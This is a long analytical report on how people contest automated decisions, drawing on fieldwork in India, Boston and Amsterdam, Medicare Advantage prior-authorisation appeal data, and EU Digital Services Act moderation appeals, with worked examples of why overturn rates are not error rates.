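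The RDW had provisionally approved Tesla FSD Supervised by 16 April 2026, when the European Transport Safety Council sent it questions about the decision (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, ETSC, 2026). Nothing suggests that the thank-you messages helped. In June, the RDW published a step-by-step account of how it had reached its decision, according to *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026).

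Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has done something similar in Washington, DC, where it was waiting for a city report that would help decide whether it could operate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had encouraged supporters to write to city hall while paying two lobbyists $10,000 a month each. The blogger Andy Masley writes in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* that 1,500 residents got in touch. Waymo had no service in Washington yet, so they can't have been satisfied customers there, though some may have ridden in its cars elsewhere.

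It can be difficult to tell whether support is organised or spontaneous. In Boston, Paul Baier ran a petition in favour of Waymo. In an update titled *I just connected with someone at Waymo*, Baier (2025) told signatories that the company's head of public policy campaigns would introduce him to a group with a few thousand active supporters. A resident's petition was becoming part of a larger campaign, and someone who signed it in October might not have known.

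Organised support can also be sincere. In August 2023, a message on the mailing list of the National Federation of the Blind of California, *Advocacy Opportunity to Ride in Autonomous Vehicle in San Francisco August 10*, asked members for comments, "however brief", backing wider permits for Waymo and its rival Cruise. Blind people cannot drive, so they have good reasons of their own to want driverless taxis. Their comments joined others in a California proceeding. Waymo also contributed an open letter to the proceeding, *Accelerate the deployment of autonomous vehicles in San Francisco*, which it hosted on its website.

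Officials can look for messages that arrive in a burst just after a company's appeal, or that share phrases and links. They can also ask writers how they heard about the issue, whether they have used the system, and whether they have any connection with the company. These are common-sense checks, and there is very little research on how well they work for praise of AI systems. Even with these checks, the number of messages mostly reflects how well somebody organised the campaign. A rider's account of a particular journey is useful whoever prompted it, but a safety regulator can learn almost nothing about safety from a thousand excited messages.

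### Measuring satisfaction

Many #Keep4o posts consisted largely of praise for GPT-4o, but a complaints department would probably have filed them as complaints. Most complaint systems don't record satisfaction, and their totals are a poor guide even to mistakes. Suppose two benefit offices each make 100,000 automated decisions. The first gets 1% wrong and half of those people complain, which makes 500 complaints. The second gets 5% wrong but makes complaining so hard that only a tenth of those people do, which also makes 500. The second office has made five times as many mistakes, and neither total shows how the other claimants fared.

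Asking people whether they are happy introduces a different error. The debt that ended up on Tomas's file may now be missing from the file of the man who owes it, and if that man gets a loan as a result, he has good reason to be pleased with the bank's software. If a bank approves 600 people, 60 of them only because of such gaps, all 600 could say they are satisfied even though a tenth of the approvals are wrong. Some of the 60 may change their minds when they can't keep up the payments.

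Surveys of customers also miss people who deal with a system without choosing to use it. In slides for Oregon legislators, Waymo cited a survey in which over a third of its San Francisco riders had used its taxis to connect to public transport. The survey covered only riders, so it could not show what cyclists or bus drivers thought of sharing the road with the cars.

A bank or benefit office could learn more by randomly sampling the people its software has made decisions about, checking each decision against the full facts, and asking both those accepted and those refused what they thought. Little published research does this. Experiments record how people feel about imagined or staged decisions, the #Keep4o studies follow one hashtag about one product, and the fullest account of how ratings affected a model comes from the company that trained it. Hardly anyone has studied the thank-you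 letters people send to a bank or benefit office after its software treats them well.

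## Interviews and fieldwork on the barriers people meet

People who think a decision is wrong may still say nothing, perhaps because they can't take a day off work to object or because they fear the official they would have to face. Experiments give a poorer picture of these obstacles than surveys do, or interviews with applicants, their helpers and officials.

### The people the researchers met

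The most detailed fieldwork is about decisions that officials made without algorithms. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people pursued land deeds in rural India and affordable housing around Boston. Governments are developing algorithms to allocate housing, and the researchers wanted to know what obstacles applicants already faced.

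Near Chennai, Naveena Karusala visited three villages of the Irula, an Indigenous people. Families there were applying for a patta, a free land deed they need before they can build a house through a government scheme, and the process took years. She spoke with 20 applicants, 18 of them women, in groups, and interviewed two coordinators and a lawyer from a local charity, as well as six officials and village leaders. Around Boston, the team interviewed six people who were seeking housing assistance or trying to keep it, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority employees.

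For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional letter in which their city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and had used AI in the investigation. The letter warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then read a page about the software, which was based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed but was still not using in January 2024. Yurrita and colleagues concluded that people need cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clear responsibility for mistakes.

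In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) made a two-minute video to explore the officials' side. It shows a car that photographs rubbish in the street so the city knows where to send collectors. People feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree with them on what to do. The city then writes the car's purpose on its side, discards personal data, has a person check the images and keeps the model up to date.

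The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and asked what would make such a system difficult to run. From their answers, Alfrink and colleagues drew up a list of 13 obstacles:

- Five concern the public: what people know, how they reach the city, whether their feedback gets to the developers, who complains, and who takes part in consultations.
- Three concern political control, outside oversight and the procedures for settling disputes.
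- Five concern the city's own capacity: fragmented departments, poor systems for accountability, staff who don't understand AI, contracts with suppliers, and too little time and money.

These studies involved 82 people in all, enough to show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how common it is. If an obstacle affects one applicant in ten, a random group of 20 has an 88% chance of including someone affected, and a random group of six has a 47% chance. But if one person in a random group of six reports the obstacle, the share of all applicants affected could plausibly be from under 1% to 64%.

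None of the groups was a random sample. Karusala and colleagues met most of their applicants through the charity, lawyers and case managers, so they probably missed many people who never found help. A charity worker also translated the conversations in Tamil, which may have discouraged criticism of the charity. Everyone Yurrita and colleagues interviewed had at least a bachelor's degree, and a few said they wouldn't have bothered to read about the software outside an interview.

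None of the three studies asked people about a real automated decision against them. The closest is the account of a Boston lawyer who was preparing a case against an algorithm landlords used to screen tenants. Software may create new obstacles or remove some old ones, as Karusala and colleagues acknowledge, but it won't by itself shorten the journey to a government office.

### Not knowing that software decided

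Most people don't know that public bodies use automated decisions. In November 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, commissioned a survey of 3,513 UK residents through a panel described in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. The survey found that 93% had heard of driverless cars but only 18% knew about the use of AI for welfare benefits, according to Say's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (2025). *How do people feel about AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) notes that software for assessing benefit claims was already in use but got less public attention than facial recognition in policing.

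Swedes are not much better informed, although almost 90% of them use the internet every day. Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk report in *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?* that 76.9% of respondents to a national survey in late 2024 did not know that computers make some public-sector decisions. About half of those contacted replied. *Medborgarnas inställning till automatiskt beslutsfattande*, by Denk, Hedström and colleagues (2020), reported similar figures for western Sweden, 80% in 2018 and 78% in 2019. The share who knew in 2024 may be lower than the 23% who said they did, because the question itself stated that computers make such decisions, and some people may not have wanted to look ignorant.

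Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), in *Automation scenarios*, likewise say that only a minority of citizens are aware of automated decisions in the public sector. They surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in 2021, using samples designed to represent each population. Only 15% to 17% of those invited took part, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

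Their respondents read short descriptions of possible systems and rated them from 1 to 4, with higher scores being more favourable. Software that sorts job seekers into groups for training and support averaged 2.47 in Germany, 2.35 in Sweden and 2.27 in Estonia. Software that predicts harm to children averaged 2.79 in Germany, 2.90 in Sweden and 2.85 in Estonia. The differences between countries are small, and people in all three liked the child-protection system better than the one for job seekers. A general question about trust in automation would therefore not reliably show which decisions they might object to.

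People can know that software was involved in a decision without knowing their rights. When ICO (2025) showed people in the UK a list of information rights, 76% of the online population knew of at least one, and 49% knew of the right to have data erased. Neither figure measures how many know that they can ask a human to review an automated decision.

The organisation may not know that its decisions are automated either. The British regulator spoke to 30 employers and found that many were probably making hiring decisions by software alone without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Such an employer is unlikely to tell rejected applicants about rights that it doesn't know they have.

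People who do learn about the software may get an explanation they can't use. The page in the holiday rental study listed the person's street as adding 3.87 to the risk of fraud and an anonymous report as adding 2.5. One interviewee said, "Don't give me these numbers," and asked which requirement they had missed. All 21 interviewees wanted the reason for the decision before anything else, because it would tell them whether they had broken a rule unknowingly, whether the city had overlooked their licence, or whether it had accused them of a rental that never happened.

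In the last case alone, some of them wanted to challenge the software as well as the result, because it is hard to prove that no tourist ever stayed. The information they wanted in that case depended on their background. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, since they couldn't see how to use the information. Those with more technical knowledge asked about the data, bias and privacy. Those who had worked on fairness in AI also wanted to question how the developers had built the model. Yurrita and colleagues suggest starting with a short, plain reason and letting people ask for more, ideally in conversation with an official.

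A person can also win an appeal without understanding why they were denied. The housing authority denied a Boston applicant priority status. She appealed and won, but told the researchers she still didn't know why it had turned her down. Her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the appeal.

### Nobody to ask

Amsterdam's civil servants said that residents struggle to find the right department. People with a parking problem tend to contact their district office, which has to pass the question to parking enforcement. Parking enforcement may then have to send an officer to the street. The civil servants preferred to keep one central telephone number and sort calls internally rather than have a separate contact point for digital matters, because residents can't be expected to know whether an algorithm caused their problem. That works only if the call reaches someone who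 understands the system. Some developers were answering residents' emails themselves, although this was not their job.

Sundberg and colleagues describe a change in Swedish rules under which the tax agency no longer has to specify a decision-maker for certain automated decisions. Leaving out the name is accurate, since no official made the decision, but a taxpayer who receives the letter may then have nobody to ask for on the telephone.

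Having an official to ask is not enough if that official won't help. Some Irula applicants went several times, on their own, to the officer responsible for land deeds and learned nothing about the procedure. In Boston, refusal letters included information about appeals and legal services, but many recipients still did not contact a lawyer.

Outsourcing makes it harder to tell who is responsible. One interviewee in the holiday rental study thought a supplier should repair its faulty software but the city should answer to the resident, who cannot know who built it. The Dutch respondents in Alon-Barkat and colleagues' experiment were more forgiving of public bodies that outsourced.

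Amsterdam already has a clearer arrangement for its parking fines. Cars with cameras read number plates and check whether the driver has paid. If not, a human reviewer checks four photographs for exceptions, such as someone unloading, and can send an inspector if in doubt. Anyone who gets a fine can see photographs of the car and its number plate on a website and appeal there within six weeks. A holiday rental case would be harder to present this way, because a photograph can't show whether a guest was paying.

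### Time, money and missed letters

Applicants lost wages and paid for transport and photocopies each time they visited a government office near Chennai, and they usually needed more than one visit. Families also needed several other documents before they could apply for a deed. Some officials demanded bribes just to acknowledge an application, especially from families who came without the charity. People living from day to day had little reason to give up a day's pay for a house they might get years later.

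Boston applicants had to travel less but could lose their place by missing a letter. Waiting lists lasted for years, and the housing authority periodically removed people who did not answer its requests for information. Applicants generally had ten days to respond. One woman had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when she discovered that her name was no longer on the list, and staff told her to reapply.

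The authority set deadlines so that homes wouldn't stand empty while applicants decided whether to respond. It sent letters by certified mail, which requires a signature, because applicants' telephone numbers often changed. But someone who collected their post from a shelter once a week could lose most of the ten days before opening the letter. One employee allowed for this by waiting a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to a shelter, but applicants couldn't count on other employees to do the same.

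Amsterdam's civil servants described the city's procedures as costly, stressful and still heavily dependent on paper mail. The holiday rental interviewees weighed the cost of a challenge against the fine when they considered paying for legal advice. A few thought the city should compensate people for the time they spent proving the software wrong.

### Fear of retaliation and of making trouble

Residents of one Irula village said the head of the village council had moved them down the queue for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Women were reluctant to meet officials alone. Several said that, unlike educated people, they couldn't "speak well or courageously". Most of the officials and local leaders came from dominant castes, and the charity's lawyer said some of these leaders relied on Irula families' labour and so did not want them to have permanent homes.

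The Irula applicants were still willing to press their claims, particularly as a group. Some Boston applicants did not want to appeal at all. The woman who won her appeal had come from El Salvador, and she at first refused to challenge the decision because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to "stir up trouble". Even after winning, she told the researchers that she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody.

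Karusala and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from people's relationship with the state. The Irula had a long history of losing land and felt entitled to stay in their area, whereas some immigrants saw assistance as a favour. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a few conversations, and the two groups also faced different officials, applied for different things and had different kinds of help.

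Milder fears can also discourage people from objecting. An Amsterdam civil servant said that the city was quick to treat someone who objected as "a difficult citizen", and others said that existing procedures made people feel like offenders. Nadia, the housing benefit claimant, might worry about annoying the office that pays her rent even if nobody there would punish her.

### Language and the right words

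If a Boston employee happened to know that applicants didn't speak English, she sent them a letter translated with Google Translate. Applicants she had never met were less likely to get one. Case managers also worried that clients with cognitive impairments might misunderstand a question at a hearing and say no when they meant yes.

Even fluent English speakers could lack the legal vocabulary. American law requires housing providers to make a "reasonable accommodation" for disabled people, meaning a change to their usual rules or practices. Agencies are not supposed to insist on that phrase, but a lawyer said that applicants who didn't use it might not get the help they were due. Another lawyer described tenants who simply apologise at a hearing and promise that the problem won't happen again. A lawyer would give the authority a reason to believe that promise by saying that the client is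 in treatment for anxiety and depression, will have a new assessment and will ask a doctor about changing the medication.

Some holiday rental interviewees wanted help for similar reasons, especially when they imagined dealing with a foreign country's administration or with technical terms. Officials can misunderstand technical terms too. In Amsterdam, one civil servant's colleagues had described a model as 80% accurate because it scored 0.8 on a measure of how closely the area the software marks overlaps with the real object. That score isn't the share of correct answers, so a resident who asked how often the system was right could have been given a confident but wrong reply.

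### No reply

An application can disappear even after all this effort. Near Chennai, officials sometimes denied having received one, or forgot about it until someone reminded them. A Boston applicant twice reached the top of the list for a rent voucher, and both times the authority told her she had not answered its request for updated information. She suspected the authority would not take her seriously until someone with more power spoke for her, so she turned to housing lawyers, city councillors and news channels.

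Civil servants in Amsterdam told Alfrink and colleagues in 2022 that complaints often reach the city but it fails to act on them. At the time, the system for tracking software faults accepted reports from staff but not directly from residents, and the city had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain its models. A resident could therefore get a polite answer from one department without the developers hearing about the complaint. If an outside supplier ran the software, the city might have to wait until the contract ended to add a new requirement, and contracts typically lasted three years.

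Staff shortages make this worse. One civil servant compared complaints about AI with freedom of information requests, which the people responsible were two years behind in handling. A face-to-face discussion like the one in the video would often take more staff time than the city had available.

### What charity workers and lawyers did

Karusala and colleagues call the help they saw "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer. The helper stays with a task until the person being helped considers it finished.

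The coordinators near Chennai, who were Irula themselves, spent much of their time making it hard for officials to lose applications. They told families to keep a copy of the application, wrote the submission date on the copy, and asked the official to sign it at every follow-up meeting, sometimes held every week or two. If the official still did not respond, they could file a request under India's Right to Information Act to find out where the application was.

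They also appealed to officials' superiors. On Mondays, the head of the district administration, known as the collector, received petitions with the lower officials present. Karusala watched a coordinator hand over an application, and the collector then called up the responsible officer and told him to oversee it. The charity's lawyer could threaten to go to court. After a village leader ignored repeated requests for a working water supply, the lawyer intervened and the leader had it connected immediately.

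In Boston, case managers helped people prepare documents and meet deadlines. One noticed that staff were asking a client for information that state rules did not require. The client could have been refused if, like some undocumented immigrants, they had been unable to supply it. Another case manager persuaded reluctant clients to appeal by explaining the options in their own language and bringing in a friend they trusted. Lawyers got extra time for people who had missed a deadline.

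Lawyers also coached clients to answer briefly and stay calm. One lawyer thought hearing officers tend to believe the housing authority over the tenant, because the authority seems to have no reason to misrepresent the facts, while the tenant could lose a home. A hearing officer said she decided on legal grounds, not on behavior, though she agreed that a lawyer helped keep a hearing on track. The study did not compare results for tenants with and without lawyers, so it doesn't show whether the coaching made a difference.

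An advocate can matter even in a hopeless case. One woman accepted that she had no legal defence against losing her rent voucher but still wished that someone had stood beside her at an intimidating hearing. She said she would at least have left with "my dignity and my self worth".

Getting this help depended partly on where people lived. Near Chennai, the coordinators went door to door in small villages and recorded which documents each family lacked. In Boston, the helpers served a larger and more varied population, so they tried to find people through schools, the housing court and referrals from other agencies. There were too few housing lawyers, and most of their organisations focused on people who were about to lose a home, so someone whose application had failed was less likely to get a lawyer.

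The holiday rental interviewees wanted similar support. They generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen and could handle unusual situations, and many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a separate experiment in which explanations and a right of appeal made automated decisions seem fairer to people. That fits the interviews, but people who consider an appeal fair can still be too frightened or busy to use it.

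### Whose job it is to find mistakes

In the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, Koulu and Esko object that if offices rely on complaints to discover faults, the people wronged by the software end up checking it for them. They accept that an easy complaint form is good in itself, but warn that an office may overlook faults that nobody reports. The holiday rental interviewees broadly agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes was not their responsibility. One wanted the city's employees to contest the software's result before sending a letter.

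Complaints also give an uneven picture of where the faults are. Wealthier areas of Amsterdam report stray rubbish more often than poorer ones and, according to the civil servants, get better service than is fair. The city used cameras to find rubbish partly to reduce this imbalance. If it adjusted the software after every complaint, the most confident residents could regain their advantage. Some civil servants replied that a change prompted by one person may still be worth making if most residents benefit.

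An office can take over only some of this work, because people know things about their own lives that it doesn't. Nadia knows that her employer paid two months' wages together, which an auditor who sees only the total may not notice. But once she has reported it, the office should be responsible for finding the other claimants with double payments.

People who challenge decisions together can share the work and spot patterns. Suppose a fault affects 200 claimants, four complain, and a different official handles each complaint. A charity that helped all four could notice the repeated mistake, while each official would see only one unusual case. Most of the holiday rental interviewees would have dealt with their own case first, but they thought challenging the software itself was more realistic as a group. One said they would not try to discredit the system if nobody else in their social circle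 had received the letter, but might join a consortium if others had.

Near Chennai, a group of women whose husbands had disappeared could not get the cards that entitle widows to benefits, because they had no death certificates. The collector had refused them repeatedly, but issued the cards right away after the women went together to demand them and the protest attracted press attention. Karusala and colleagues could not tell whether the exception would apply to women who came later. In Boston, legal organisations achieved a more lasting change. They used a public consultation to shorten the period for which housing authorities check applicants' criminal records, so later applicants benefited without having to complain.

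But groups need people with time to organise them. The lawyer preparing the tenant-screening case relied on housing charities to find people the algorithm had rejected. The team also supported those people and tested which applications the algorithm would accept. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund such groups while leaving them independent. Without that funding, contesting decisions as a group mostly moves the work from individuals to charities that may have just as little time.

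Offices can also prevent some disputes by asking questions before refusing anyone. Karusala and colleagues propose that software request more information when a case is close to the cut-off. This would catch some errors, but Nadia's double wages may have put her too far over the income limit to trigger a request.

Any such question also has to reach the applicant. Boston's housing authority already wrote to applicants before refusing them over a criminal record, so that they could explain the circumstances. Few replied, and staff wondered whether the letters had arrived. Karusala and colleagues suggest sending both letters and digital messages, and letting applicants name someone, such as a case manager, whom the office can also contact.

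## What appeal records show

Interviews can explain why people give up on a challenge, but measuring how many give up requires counts of all refusals and appeals. Few organisations publish both. American health insurers have to report both for their Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are a privately run alternative to Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people.

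### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers usually require prior authorisation before paying for expensive care such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. A doctor or hospital asks for approval, and the insurer decides whether the care is medically necessary. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, published the fullest counts in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

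Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%), including partial denials such as approving 10 therapy sessions out of 14. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all denials that ended in a reversal:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

About 9% of denials, or roughly 380,000, were overturned on appeal. Another 2% were appealed and upheld, and the remaining 88.5% were never appealed. The appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but appeals are still much rarer than survey answers suggest.

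Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, while Centene reversed 95.5%.

Denial rates are also hard to compare across insurers. UnitedHealth and Elevance each denied about 0.13 requests per member, but UnitedHealth's denial rate was 12.8% and Elevance's only 4.2%, because Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine care that it nearly always allows.

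A reversal does not prove that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document needed to justify the care. In that case, the insurer could have been right to deny the request at first and to approve it once the doctor sent the missing document.

Success rates also vary by type of care. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022, 28.7% of appeals in that programme succeeded. The rate was 63.9% for medical equipment and similar supplies but 22.2% for certain outpatient hospital services, which include often cosmetic operations such as nose reshaping.

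### Why an insurer might give in

The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the results for three kinds of facility. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
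| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The 95% figure for nursing facilities suggests that insurers routinely refuse care they should approve, but it could also reflect how appeals affect a plan's star rating, a public quality score. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to concede the ones it gets.

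That incentive exists for all three kinds of care, yet insurers rejected most appeals over long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation. Cost could explain part of the difference, since the average stay in 2023 cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. The success rates alone don't show whether insurers were conceding or correcting mistakes. Either way, the initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

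### Why the 2025 figures are lower

A newer analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers decisions made in 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (privately run plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

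The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) are not directly comparable, so the fall does not show that insurers became stricter. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes urgent requests, while the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, which together had 69% of members.

The averages are also calculated differently. For 2025, insurers had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members. This can change the average even when the insurers' decisions are the same. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 9,000 appeals and grants 90% of them, and the other receives 1,000 and grants 40%. Counting appeals gives (8,100 + 400) ÷ 10,000, or 85%. Weighting by members gives the midpoint of 90% and 40%, which is 65%.

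Kaiser resembles the second insurer. It had few requests per member and very few appeals in 2024, and it granted 40% of appeals in 2025, the lowest share among the six Medicare Advantage insurers in the analysis. Its share has little effect on the overall rate when all appeals are pooled, but a large effect on an average weighted by membership. The change of method could therefore explain much of the fall, though nobody can calculate how much without the missing counts.

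The method was the same for all three markets, so it is less likely to explain the gap between them in 2025. The inspector general's office has suggested that automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. The other two markets have no automatic outside review, but they also serve people with different illnesses and treatment needs, so the review rule is only one possible cause.

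### What is known about insurers' software

None of these counts separates denials made by software from denials made by a nurse or doctor, so they cannot show whether patients appeal automated denials more often or win more of those appeals.

Insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests. KFF thinks that AI and electronic filing help explain why the median response time is only about a day. In June 2025, a group of insurers promised to expand instant approvals by 2027. Fast responses are weak evidence of automated denials, because a program could approve simple requests immediately and pass the rest to a doctor. Several lawsuits allege that insurers let algorithms do much more than approve simple requests.

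In January 2026, the government also began testing tools such as AI in six states to check traditional Medicare requests for a few services, including skin substitutes and nerve-stimulating implants.

A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. This would be the first such count for these plans, though it might not distinguish careful human reviews from token ones.

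### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Even perfect records of appeals would leave the number of wrong denials unknown. Imagine an insurer that denies 100,000 requests. Patients appeal 8,000 of the denials and win 4,000 times, so the overturn rate is 50%. The insurer's reviewers are good but fallible: they reverse 90% of the wrong denials that reach them and 10% of the right ones. If *w* is the number of wrong denials among the appeals, then

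0.9*w* + 0.1(8,000 − *w*) = 4,000

and *w* is 4,000. The reviewers corrected 3,600 of these and also reversed 400 denials that were right.

This says nothing about the 92,000 denials that nobody appealed. Two insurers could publish exactly these figures and have very different records:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denials | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong denials | 20,000 | 5,000 |
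| Share of wrong denials appealed | One fifth | Four fifths |
| Wrong denials appealed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Right denials appealed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Successful appeals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of wrong denials corrected | 18% | 72% |
| Wrong denials left standing | 16,400 | 1,400 |

The first insurer makes four times as many mistakes as the second and leaves nearly twelve times as many uncorrected, but the two have the same appeal rate and overturn rate.

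The overturn rate also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they caught only 40% of the wrong denials among the same 8,000 appeals, they would reverse 1,600 wrong denials and 400 correct ones. The overturn rate would drop to 25%, and the insurer would look more accurate only because the reviewers had done worse.

Suppose that every Medicare Advantage denial reversed on appeal in 2024 was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right. The share of all denials that were wrong could still be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal figures cannot narrow the range.

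People with strong cases are probably somewhat more likely to appeal, especially when a doctor decides whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and this would make mistakes rarer among the unappealed denials. But missed letters, lost wages and fear of officials also keep people from appealing, however strong their case.

### Complaints to the platforms themselves

Online platforms make far more decisions than insurers and have to disclose more about how they make them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts something a user posted must send a statement of reasons to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements from eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025.

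TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. The other platforms' labels are harder to believe. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it had acted almost as soon as the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, while their separate summary reports described extensive automated moderation. Software clearly does much of this work, but the database does not reliably show which decisions were automated.

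Users often win when they complain to a platform. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The share is higher in the latest count, Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up reports from very large platforms for the second half of 2025. These platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%.

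The difference between 30% and 39.1% may not be a trend. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the second half of 2025 was the first period for which platforms had to use a common reporting format, introduced to make the data clearer. The total also combines very different businesses. The online shop SHEIN reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it ruled on, TikTok in 46.2% and YouTube in 9.6%. The 39.1% excludes Google Search because it reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

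YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, reviews complaints strictly or receives many hopeless complaints. It imposed 1.5 million suspensions on users for complaints it considered clearly unfounded, more than 90% of all such suspensions by the platforms Maynard examined. That fits the explanation that it receives many hopeless complaints, but YouTube itself decided which ones were unfounded.

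The reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, though Maynard calls it the nearest thing to one that platforms give themselves. According to the trade publication Global Dating Insights, TikTok's later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, which implies that 2.4% were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on. Both percentages can be true, because the first covers automated decisions in general and the second covers only those that users disputed.

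The underlying numbers are less consistent. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative against content that broke its rules. If 2.4% of those were mistakes, it made about 6.2 million mistakes. But TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times. That is more than the estimated number of mistakes, and not everyone whose post TikTok wrongly removed will have complained. Some of the complaints may have concerned other kinds of decisions or earlier months. TikTok may also reverse some correct decisions, or its checks may miss some wrong ones.

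Complaints from people who want a post removed may fare worse than complaints from people who want one restored. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question to the Commission (Arimont, 2026), cites a test by HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid reported illegal content to large platforms and complained when they refused to act. Its complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% of the time in 2025. These results come from cases that one organisation chose, but they show that a particular kind of complainant can succeed far less often than the 39% average.

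The appeal form can also affect the result. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree with a decision or to supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. A low overturn rate may therefore be partly due to users having little chance to make their case.

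### Disputes decided outside the platform

Very few users go to an out-of-court body after their internal complaint fails. According to Maynard, users submitted 14,989 disputes to certified bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 failed internal complaints. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 85.5% of the decisions went against the platform.

Much of that 85.5% probably comes from cases where the platform sent no evidence. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), 7,378 of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions that year were defaults, which it may issue in the user's favour if the platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. The centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%). Including defaults, users won 88% of cases.

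User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, but in 72.1% of those that involved a full legal review. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an overview of five bodies by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and so have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but they also publish numbers that reflect badly on it. User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of those because they fell outside the law's scope.

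The 59% at Appeals Centre Europe is itself an average of very different disputes:

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed with the content | Platform overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's own content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A decision to leave up content the user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People who had lost their accounts were the least likely to get a review. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the platforms mostly said they could not find the content or sent something else, such as the text of the user's profile. The few suspensions that the centre reviewed may be unusual.

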